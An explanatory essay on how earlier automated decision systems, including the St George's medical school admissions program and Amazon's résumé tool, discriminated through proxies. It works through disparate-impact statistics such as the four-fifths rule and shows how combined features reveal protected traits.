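# How earlier automated decision systems discriminated, and what they show about the risks of simple models

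## How a scoring system makes a decision, and when the result counts as discrimination

An automated decision system follows a set procedure to turn recorded information about a person into a number or category. An organisation then uses that result to decide whether to offer the person an interview, grant them a loan, allow them parole or investigate them for fraud. Employers, medical schools, hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices used points systems, statistical formulas and classifiers long before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed. Some of these systems treated women, ethnic minorities or foreign nationals worse than other people. Often they did not use race or sex directly, but used other information that was correlated with it.

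The practice began in insurance, as Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, recounts. American life insurers started charging different rates by race in 1881, and when activists objected, the companies pointed to average death rates. In the 1920s and 1930s Chicago sociologists proposed regression analysis for parole decisions in Illinois. Credit bureaus took up statistical scoring widely from the 1960s, as a replacement for reports on a borrower's "character" that rested largely on personal interviews. (Until late in the century people, many of them women, did most of the computing.)

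Defenders of scoring have repeatedly argued that a score is fair because it is accurate. Insurers in the 1970s promoted this idea as "actuarial fairness", meaning that each person should pay for their own risk. In the same decade Fair, Isaac & Company, which sold credit "scorecards", appealed to statistical objectivity to oppose legislation that would have banned them. Discrimination law gives accuracy some weight, but less than the insurers wanted.

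### One applicant, four systems

Ana, an invented applicant, wants a job at a call centre. Her form records three years of experience, a mark of 70 out of 100 on a typing test, and a home 12 miles from the office. Each of these is a feature, a piece of information the system takes as input.

The crudest system is a fixed rule, such as "reject anyone who lives more than 15 miles away". Ana passes, and she would pass with any typing mark. But the rule rejects someone who lives 15.1 miles away and passes someone who lives 14.9 miles away, although the distances are nearly the same. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, reports a similar complaint about the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that researchers built from specialists' rules. The complaint was that the rules were true-or-false,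 while most things in life come in degrees.

A points score allows for degrees. Suppose a manager sets the weights by hand, with ten points for each year of experience, half a point for each typing mark, and two points off for each mile:

score = (10 × 3) + (0.5 × 70) − (2 × 12) = 41

The manager has also set a cut-off score of 45, and Ana is rejected because she scored below it. If she had lived ten miles away, she would have scored exactly 45 and passed.

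With a regression formula, nobody sets the weights by hand. The call centre has records of past employees, including how many months each one stayed. Those records are the training data, and months stayed is the target, the recorded quantity that the formula is there to predict. A computer searches for the weights that bring the predicted months as close as possible to the real ones, usually by making the sum of the squared errors as small as it can. Say the search ends here:

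months = 4 + (2 × years) + (0.1 × typing mark) − (0.5 × miles)

Ana's prediction is 4 + 6 + 7 − 6 = 11 months. The company interviews people with a prediction of at least 12 months, so she misses an interview by one month. The half-month deduction for each mile came from the records, not from a decision by anyone at the company.

A classifier also works from past cases, but it predicts a category, here "stayed a year" or "left sooner". Logistic regression, a common kind, computes a weighted sum s and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s). If s = −1 + (0.3 × years) + (0.03 × typing mark) − (0.2 × miles), Ana's s is −0.4 and her probability of staying a year is about 0.40, which is below a cut-off of 0.5. At ten miles, her probability would be exactly 0.5. These invented numbers were chosen so that the different methods give the same result; real systems would give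 different results for many applicants. More flexible classifiers don't rely on a single weighted sum. A decision tree, for instance, can count distance against people with little experience and ignore it for everyone else.

All four systems take a short, fixed list of features and return one output for one purpose. A large language model has billions of weights, learned from enormous amounts of text. It can read Ana's whole covering letter, answer questions about it and then do an unrelated task. It is far more flexible and general, but an employer can still use it to produce a score and apply a cut-off.

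### Where people make the choices

Once the weights and the cut-off are in place, anyone can check the arithmetic. The contestable decisions come earlier. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following a paper by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, lists five places where discrimination can enter without anybody intending it: the definition of the target, the labelling of past cases, the collection of those cases, the selection of features, and proxies. (Someone can also build a discriminatory system on purpose.)

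The target is probably the least visible of these choices. The call centre picked months stayed, which is easy to count. Rieke and Bogen (2018) found in *Help Wanted*, an examination of American hiring tools, that many employers treat long tenure as a simple sign of a good hire. If the call centre had picked calls resolved or supervisors' ratings instead, different people would have scored highest. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, traffic and unreliable buses will make them late more often. The company's definition then puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues at the rest of the job.

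Next, somebody chooses which past cases to use, including which years and which employees. Somebody also labelled each case, perhaps long ago. If supervisors rated men too generously, a system fitted to their ratings will tend to predict that men perform better. If the labels are earlier selectors' decisions, the system will reproduce those decisions, as happened at St George's medical school in London and, reportedly, at Amazon. The call centre also doesn't know how long the people it turned away would have stayed, only how long its employees did, and no fitting procedure can fill that gap.

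Leaving a feature out can also change the result. If Ana speaks three languages and the form has no box for them, they add nothing to her score. The cut-off matters too. Lowering it from 45 to 40 would get her an interview with no change to the formula, and employers may well set it by how many interviews they have time for. An applicant who scores 44 is nearly the same as one who scores 45, but Rieke and Bogen warn that scores and ranked lists can make such differences look larger to recruiters than they are.

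### Proxies, and two kinds of discrimination

The law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex, age or nationality. The main US law against employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability.

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected characteristic. First names are an everyday example, because most people who read "Susan" at the top of a form will guess the applicant's sex and nearly always be right. Most proxies are weaker. Rieke and Bogen mention an employer that found distance from work to be the best single predictor of how long its workers stayed, but also found that it correlated strongly with race. In Ana's points score, if one ethnic group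 lives on average eight miles further from work than another, its members lose 16 more points on average, even though the form doesn't include ethnicity. Those 16 points are worth as much as 1.6 years of experience.

Proxies are awkward because they can also predict the target, meaning the outcome the employer cares about. People with long commutes may really quit sooner, even if commute length also sorts them by race. A feature's correlation with the target therefore doesn't rule out that it is a proxy for race.

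Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A bar owner discriminates directly if he rejects a qualified woman because he wants a male bartender. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law, means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Suppose a shop hires only assistants who are at least 5 feet 8 inches tall. The rule applies to everyone, but it excludes most women and only a minority of men. The shop will struggle to justify it if shorter assistants could do the work with a stepladder.

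The same proxy can involve direct or indirect discrimination. If the call centre's manager added the distance penalty to keep out residents of a district because of their ethnicity, that is direct discrimination, even though it works through a proxy. If the manager only wanted to reduce turnover, it is at most indirect discrimination, depending on whether the penalty can be justified. Some unfair decisions count as neither. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a system may sort people into new groups that don't match any protected characteristic, and most discrimination statutes then don't apply, however arbitrary the sorting.

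### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Indirect discrimination shows up in results, so finding it requires comparing outcomes between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the call centre, and 60 men and 42 women pass the screen. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, which is 0.60 for the men and 0.42 for the women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the women, this is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

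The usual American test is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 0.60 is 0.48, so the call centre would have needed to pass 48 women, but it passed 42.

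A ratio on its own is a poor guide when the numbers are small. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, which looks worse than 0.70, but one more successful woman would lift it to 0.83 and clear the bar. So analysts add a significance test. A common one, the two-proportion z test, divides the gap between the two selection rates by the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

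z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for everyone together, 102 out of 200, or 0.51. The denominator is about 0.071 and the gap is 0.18, so z is about 2.5. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant, because a gap that large in either direction would occur less than one time in twenty if men and women had equal chances. A gap as large as this one would occur about one time in a hundred. For the group of ten men and ten women, z is only 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap.

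American employment practice commonly finds adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The call centre's screen meets both conditions. The guidelines themselves are more flexible. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The guidelines mention practical terms because statistical significance doesn't show that a gap is large enough to matter. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women pass, for example, the ratio is 0.90 and z is above 8. The gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but people can still disagree about whether six percentage points matter.

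Whether a system shows adverse impact also depends on which step one measures. Under the guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine its parts. Suppose the call centre hires 24 of the 60 men and 21 of the 42 women who passed the automated screen. The overall hiring rates are 0.24 for men and 0.21 for women, a ratio of 0.875, so the agencies would not normally examine the screen, even though its own ratio is 0.70. The guidelines make exceptions, for instance for requirements that courts have held to be unrelated to similar jobs, and their examples include height and weight minimums.

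### What a low ratio sets in motion

A finding of adverse impact triggers scrutiny but does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Hinckley Allen, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job in question and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

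Accuracy matters again at the second step. The EEOC's guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets a separate provision of the guidelines. They accept three kinds of evidence for validation. An employer can show that the content of the test is representative of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. It can also show that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job, or produce data in which scores correlate with important elements of job performance. Evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may be too weak to support ranking people.

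The call centre would surely defend its formula by pointing out that it predicts tenure. It does, at least in the records it came from, because the computer chose the weights for that purpose. Whether this should be enough is disputed. Rieke and Bogen want regulators and psychologists to debate how much a correlation should count as proof of validity when the tool is built to find correlations. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says the test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. By that standard, the typing test is easy to defend, but the distance penalty is not, since living nearby is not part of handling calls. The call centre could reply that constant turnover is expensive. It would then have to address the third step, and the possibility that a formula without the distance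 term predicts almost as well.

While Burrows was chair, the EEOC applied this framework to newer tools in its technical assistance document *Title VII and AI* (2023). The federal government has since turned against the framework. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-conscious hiring to avoid liability for unequal results. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). That article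 also stresses that much would survive, since disparate impact is part of the statute and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Employers would still need a defence but would no longer have the official method for proving it.

The two sides differ most over how good a reason an employer needs. The Justice Department's opinion would let an employer justify a practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The call centre's use of Ana's 12 miles would very likely pass that test, since lower turnover is useful to almost any business. The call centre would find it much harder to justify under a strict reading of "business necessity".

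## Copying past selections: St George's, Amazon and other applicant screeners

The call centre's formula predicted whether workers would stay or leave. Other screeners use past decisions to predict whether a selector would offer an applicant an interview or a job. This target is convenient because the records already exist and nobody has to decide what makes a good doctor or engineer. But a formula fitted to selectors' decisions can only capture what the selectors preferred.

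Suppose a college's selectors judge applicants by exam marks but, without ever writing it down, treat every woman's mark as five lower than it is. The formula that best fits their decisions, using marks and sex as features, will also deduct five marks from women. Without the deduction, the formula would disagree with the selectors about every woman they rejected because of those five marks, so it would look less accurate. If the formula is judged by how often it agrees with the selectors, improving it means copying the deduction more exactly.

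A program that copies selectors' decisions can discriminate more than they did. Suppose the selectors are inconsistent about borderline applicants, and interview 55% of the borderline men and 45% of the borderline women. The program must accept or reject each applicant, and sex is the only information it has to tell these applicants apart. It will match the selectors' decisions most often, 55% of the time for each sex, if it accepts all the borderline men and rejects all the borderline women. This widens the gap between the men's and women's acceptance rates from 10 percentage points to 100.

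### St George's builds its program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. He assessed applications himself, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* he mainly wanted to save time. He also hoped for consistency, since a program would always treat the same form the same way.

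The first sift mattered a great deal because it eliminated most applicants, and most of those who survived it got an offer. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports about 12 applicants for each of 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those.

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, wrote rules that imitated them, and kept modifying the rules. In 1979 the program and the panel graded the same applicants, and the program matched the panel at a level of 90 to 95%. By 1982 it was doing all the initial screening. (It isn't clear what the 90 to 95% measured. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum describes it as how often the two agreed. A grader who is always ten points stricter than a colleague correlates with that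 colleague perfectly and never gives the same mark. Either way, the figure measured closeness to the panel.)

If the figure measured agreement on whom to interview, it is less impressive than it sounds. The panel rejected three-quarters of applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with it 75% of the time. A program would also have scored higher by copying any bias the panel had. Suppose the panel rejected 60 of 2,000 applicants because of their names or sex, the highest estimate of how many the program later rejected for those reasons in a year. A fair program would have invited those 60 and, if the number of interviews was fixed, left out 60 others whom the panel invited. Those 120 disagreements would have lowered its agreement rate by six percentage points, so it would have looked worse than a program that copied the bias.

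### Fifteen points for a name

The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, classing each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, later found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, according to IEEE Spectrum. Women lost three points on average.

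Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, saw the program apply the penalties in November 1986. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) recounts how he walked past an open office door while William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications. The screen showed questions about the applicant's sex and ethnicity. At Collier's request, Evans entered the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. Evans then changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. He explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second.

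In Collier's account a high score was bad, whereas IEEE Spectrum describes points being deducted. Collier was writing 34 years later and was hardly a neutral witness. But the two accounts match on the size of the penalty, because the gap between 19 and 37 is 18 points, the sum of 15 and 3. Collier also remembers Evans telling him that the program weighed much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women.

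Collier's test kept the exam results and everything else on the form the same, so only sex and ethnicity could explain the change in the score. Nobody could have run this test on the old panel, because an assessor can't forget a form and read it afresh with a different name at the top. IEEE Spectrum even argues that St George's was caught only because its bias was in a program. Discrimination was common in British universities at the time, but it left much less evidence elsewhere.

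According to Lowry and Macpherson, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 of them would have received offers. Collier says the school used the program for four years, which would mean up to 240 lost interviews. That total is uncertain because Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, a Times Higher Education article, presents the 60 as a figure for one year, and as a count of non-Caucasian applicants only.

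### The warnings inside the school

The school had several chances to stop the program. A senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and, Collier writes, saw nothing wrong. Within a few years, some staff grew worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. They examined the program and found rules that gave weight to names and places of birth. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules probably did come from that data, which should have alarmed the staff. If past admissions data had produced a penalty for foreign names, the assessors had been penalising foreign names.

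Evans raised the matter in 1984. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's line manager told him to keep it confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", since Collier was known to be interested in racial questions. Collier had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the students he interviewed. He wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected students, and got one reply, which didn't address his concerns. West told him in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program.

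Franglen happened to walk in during the demonstration in Evans's office. Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. Franglen answered, "It used to be worse". Collier took this as a confession. It may also mean that someone had already reduced the penalties, but no other account mentions this. The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection.

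According to Younge, the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element, and that nobody raised the point when the program came up for review. This is hard to reconcile with the 1984 memo, though both could be partly true if the line manager kept Evans's warning from the people above him. That would fit the commission's main criticism, as Lowry and Macpherson describe it, that many staff did not know what was in the program and those who did failed to report it.

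### The commission's finding

In February 1988 the commission concluded that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds. The discrimination was direct despite the proxies, because the program used surnames and birthplaces only to sort applicants by race. Lowry and Macpherson report that the finding also covered sex discrimination.

The consequences were mild. The commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but decided not to. The school cooperated with the inquiry, scrapped the program, tried to trace the people it might have wronged, and offered places to three of them.

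The commission advised other schools that everyone who takes part in selection should find out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. It also wanted a question about racial origin added to the national application form, because without that information no school could compare the racial makeup of its entrants with that of its applicants. The admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

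### A school with a good record

About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, a larger share than at neighbouring schools such as Westminster Medical School, where it was 5%. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring" because it suggested that other schools might also be discriminating.

The comparison came from Burke and Collier, who counted names among students sitting their final exams at 11 London medical schools between 1982 and 1984. The figure was 12% at St George's and 16% at the Royal Free. A British medical degree takes at least five years, so these students had entered by about 1979, before the program took over the screening. The 12% therefore reflects the choices of the human selectors and can't count in the program's favour.

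Still, minority students appeared to be well represented in every year of the student body. Younge's explanation is clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their leftover places after school exam results come out. Of the non-Caucasian students at St George's, 37% had come in through clearing, against 11% of the Caucasian students. The school admitted these students once it knew they had earned the grades. The program may have rejected some of them months earlier, although the percentages don't prove it. American enforcement agencies, which start from the overall result of a selection process, could easily have seen no problem at St George's.

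Other medical schools also showed the program's preferences. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, after St George's had dropped the program. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. We would expect this if selectors were reacting to the name on the form, and real differences between ethnic groups in, say, schooling would hardly explain it.

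Lowry and Macpherson had good grounds for saying that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already there, but "merely" may understate the harm. Panels vary, and an applicant with a foreign name might have got a sympathetic reader. The program applied the same penalty to every such applicant, and would have kept doing so after the assessors whose habits it copied had retired.

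### Whether the program was machine learning

The St George's program was not machine learning in the strict sense. *Automating Discrimination*, a law review article on AI hiring, says that in machine learning the computer, not a person, modifies the algorithm to pick out the patterns that matter. Franglen made the modifications himself. He may have used statistics to choose the weights, since he told his colleagues that the rules came from admissions data, but the published accounts don't describe his calculations.

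Although he worked by hand, his method was close to what a computer does when it fits a regression. He changed the rules, compared the results with the panel's decisions, and repeated this until the two matched. A regression would also have been fitted to decisions like the panel's, and the effect on an applicant named Patel would have been the same.

Because a person had written the program, it contained an explicit category for race, with a penalty attached, which staff could find by reading the rules. A computer that fits weights to the words on a résumé needs no such category.

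### Amazon's résumé tool

Nearly everything the public knows about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Dastin relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon declined to comment on the tool's problems.

Amazon began the work in 2014, and its team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral.

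The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. They gave little weight to skills that were common among the applicants, such as programming in particular languages. If almost every applicant for a programming job lists the same languages, those languages can't help a model tell the applicants apart, but their writing style could. One source said the models favoured verbs that turned up more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

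Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. The sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways, since the rest of the résumé carried much of the same information. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

Sexism was only part of the reason. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described the results as almost random. A tool can be nearly random and biased at once, if it knows little about skill and what it has picked up instead is partly sex. Even if the team had found every gendered word, Amazon would still have had a tool that couldn't find good engineers. (It kept a cut-down version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.)

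It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. The two statements are compatible if "evaluate" means making a formal assessment. But a recruiter who sees a list of five-star candidates will probably call some of them first.

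None of the faults Dastin reports involves applicants' names. People who say that Amazon's AI "penalised names" have probably confused it with St George's, where applicants could lose 15 points because of their surname.

### How a word gets a negative weight

Amazon has not published its method, but a penalty like the one on "women's" can arise in a simple model without anyone intending it. Suppose a company has résumés from 1,000 past applicants, of whom it hired 100. The word "women's" appears on 50 of the résumés, and the company hired two of those 50 applicants.

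| | Hired | Not hired | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" appears | 2 | 48 | 2/48 = 0.042 |
| "women's" does not appear | 98 | 852 | 98/852 = 0.115 |

Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Logistic regression, the method that turned Ana's features into a probability, works with the natural logarithm of the odds. If this word is the only feature, its weight is the logarithm of one row's odds divided by the other's:

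weight = ln(0.042 / 0.115) = ln(0.36) ≈ −1.0

A weight of −1.0 cuts a person's odds to a bit over a third of what they were. A résumé that would otherwise have a 50% chance falls to about 27%, and one with a 10% chance falls to about 4%. In a model with thousands of words, each weight also depends on the other words, but it still changes the odds in the same way.

In this kind of model, the word "women's" gets a negative weight only if people with it on their résumés did worse in past decisions. The usual explanation of the Amazon case is that most of the résumés came from men, but that alone would not produce a penalty. Suppose the company had hired five of the 50 people with the word and 95 of the 950 without it, which is 10% of each group. The odds of being hired would be 5/45 and 95/855. Both are 0.111, so the weight would be zero, even though 95% of the résumés lack the word.

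Other designs would penalise words for being rare. For example, a model might score each new résumé by how closely it resembles the ones the company already has. "Women's" would then count against an applicant because few earlier résumés contained it, even if the company had always treated women fairly. Dastin writes that the models learned by observing patterns in résumés submitted to Amazon, which could describe either design. So Amazon's tool may have copied the make-up of the applicant pool rather than biased hiring decisions. Many people say it copied biased decisions, but the article doesn't establish that.

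The example also shows that a weight can be based on very little evidence. At the average rate, the company would have hired five of the 50 people. It hired two, and the whole penalty comes from that difference of three. The standard error of the weight, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is about 0.73, so the usual 95% range runs from about −2.4 to +0.4. Because that range includes zero, these records aren't enough to conclude that the word matters at all, but the fitting procedure will still give it a weight of −1.0 unless someone sets the procedure to discount small samples.

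Amazon surely had more than 1,000 résumés, but it divided the work among 500 models, each with 50,000 terms to weigh, and many of those terms must have been rare. Even if none of the terms had any real connection with the target, about 2,500 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. This may partly explain why the results looked random, though none of Dastin's sources says so.

### Jared, Thomas and Africa

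Three similar stories circulate about résumé screeners that each relied on an absurd or alarming word. These screeners were usually built to find applicants who resembled current employees. As the journalist Hilke Schellmann explains on *AI + Hiring*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, an employer picks perhaps 50 or 100 people who are doing well, and the software looks for what their résumés have in common and compares new applicants with them. Although this method takes success at the job into account, unlike copying a selection panel, the group can contain only people the employer once chose to hire.

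The "Jared" story seems to begin with Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer, who told a reporter in 2018 that a client had been vetting a résumé screener. An audit found that the tool's two top predictors of job performance were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. The client did not use the tool. Schellmann, who spoke to the lawyer and retells the story on the podcast, supposes that a few successful employees happened to be called Jared.

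Chance could do this. If one person in a hundred has a particular name or hobby, the probability that three or more of 50 successful employees share it by luck is about 1.4%. But résumés contain many names, hobbies, towns and schools. If the software checks 500 items that are each this common, on average about seven will turn up three or more times by luck, and each of those will be at least six times as common among the successful employees as among people in general.

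Other writers have been less careful with the story. McCormack and Schwarz, in *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired*, a commentary for the New York Civil Liberties Union, list it among "real instances" of bias and give no source. OnLabor's *What's the deal with algorithmic discrimination* calls the tool notorious and says it also selected for affluence. That is a reasonable guess about lacrosse players, but nobody has published data on whom the tool would have picked.

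The "Thomas" and "Africa" examples come from Schellmann's reporting for her book *The Algorithm*, which she discussed in an interview with Quartz. Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer, told her that one screener he examined used "Africa" as a predictor, as in "African American". Another evaluator, unnamed in the interview, found that a different screener used "Thomas" as a predictor.

"Africa" is by far the more serious of the two. A tool that scores people on that word comes close to scoring them on race, and Schellmann says that this would amount to race discrimination. But she doesn't say whether the word raised or lowered an applicant's score. In the other two stories, "Jared" was an advantage and "Thomas" apparently was too, so the harm fell on everyone with a different name.

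Schellmann's other sources suggest that such faults are common. Willner found problematic variables in about a quarter of the screeners he looked at, and said that the bias was discovered only when a client brought in an outside auditor, never by the vendors themselves. John Scott of APTMetrics, a consulting firm, found problems in all five screeners he looked at. These proportions are worrying if they are typical, but five screeners is a tiny sample, the interview doesn't give the number Willner examined, and companies may be more likely to call in a lawyer when they already suspect something. Burrows, then the EEOC's chair, estimated in 2023 that more than 80% of employers used AI in hiring decisions, and a handful of private audits is limited evidence about a market of that size.

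Outsiders cannot check these stories. Schellmann says the lawyers she spoke to had signed non-disclosure agreements and could not name the vendors or employers. The American Civil Liberties Union similarly complains that vendors' claims to have tested for bias can't be checked because the software is proprietary. Nobody has published the name of any of the three tools, the data behind it or the size of the weight on the word, so the public record doesn't show whether "Jared", "Thomas" and "Africa" barely changed applicants' scores or decided who got an interview.

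## How other information stands in for a protected characteristic

Amazon's models had no field for an applicant's sex, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people by sex after the company had neutralised the gendered words it found. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, which means that the data contain several copies of the same fact, so deleting one leaves the others. A résumé may reveal a woman's sex through her first name, college, sports team and choice of verbs. Leaving sex off the form, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", removes only the most obvious copy.

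Other information can stand in for sex without the system working out anyone's sex. The fitting procedure gives weight to whatever is associated with the target. If selectors approved fewer women in the past, anything that distinguishes women's forms from men's will help to predict the selectors' decisions. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that if the target is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

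### Single features and combinations

A degree from a women's college nearly reveals a person's group on its own, as do many surnames. Weerts and colleagues call a single feature like this a simple proxy. They call features that reveal the group only in combination a complex proxy, and imagine a school that took only boys until a certain year and then became mixed. Having attended the school is weak evidence of sex, because many later graduates are women, and age alone is hardly evidence at all. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man.

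In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) gives the example of language and country. Speaking Polish at home is poor evidence that someone is an immigrant if the home might be in Poland, but strong evidence if it is in Norway. Someone who checks features one at a time could reasonably approve both language and country without noticing that together they can reveal who is an immigrant.

### A model with only an address

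Suppose a lender has had 1,000 applicants from group one and 1,000 from group two. It approved 60% of group one and 30% of group two, an impact ratio of 0.50. The applicants live in two areas. Area A is 80% group one, and area B is 80% group two. Within each group, the lender approved people at the same rate in both areas. It now fits a model to these decisions, with area as the only feature. The model's predictions are the average approval rates:

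area A = (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 54%

area B = (0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 36%

With a cut-off at 50%, the model accepts everyone in area A and nobody in area B. So 80% of group one and 20% of group two pass, and the impact ratio falls to 0.25. The model's only information about anyone's group is where they live, but it treats group two worse than the lender's staff did. It also rejects the 200 members of group one who live in area B.

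Most of the damage comes from the cut-off, as it did with the borderline men and women whom the college's program had to accept or reject. Area is an imperfect guide to group, so the predicted approval rates for the two areas, 54% and 36%, are closer together than the groups' real rates of 60% and 30%. If the lender approved people at random, using the prediction for their area as their chance of approval, the groups would pass at 50.4% and 39.6%. That is a ratio of 0.79, which is better than the 0.5 of the old decisions. A cut-off of 30% would have accepted everyone, while 55% would have been too high for anyone to pass.

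Leaving the group off the form helped a little. If the model had used group as a feature, it would have predicted 60% for group one and 30% for group two, and the same cut-off would have accepted everyone in group one and no one in group two.

### Adding a second proxy

Suppose the form also records which of two schools each applicant attended. The first school is 80% group one and the second is 80% group two. Assume the proxies are independent within each group, so that knowing where a member of group one lives doesn't help predict their school.

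Before anyone looks at the form, the odds that an applicant belongs to group one are 1 to 1. Living in area A is four times as common in group one as in group two, so it raises the odds to 4 to 1. Attending the first school multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

| Area and school | Share of group one | Share of group two | Probability of being in group one | Predicted approval |
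|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to group one | 64% | 4% | 94% | 58% |
| They disagree | 32% | 32% | 50% | 45% |
| Both point to group two | 4% | 64% | 6% | 32% |

With the cut-off still at 50%, only the people in the top row pass. That is 64% of group one and 4% of group two, so the impact ratio drops from 0.25 to 0.06. The model's decisions now match the lender's old ones for 60.6% of applicants, up from 59.0% with area alone. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see this small gain and probably keep the new feature.

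Much weaker proxies can also reveal a person's group when they are combined. If 101 independent features each indicate the right group for only 60% of people, a simple majority vote among them will be right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, since people who live in the same area often attend the same school, so accuracy rises more slowly as features are added. But each of Amazon's models could use some 50,000 terms.

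American lenders rarely have a record of their borrowers' race, so to look for discrimination they routinely estimate race from names and addresses, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people with the borrower's surname, then adjusts for the neighbourhood. If 40% of people with a surname are Black, the odds that a borrower with that surname is Black are 2 to 3. If Black Americans are also five times as likely as other Americans to live in the borrower's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. A later version of the method also uses first names.

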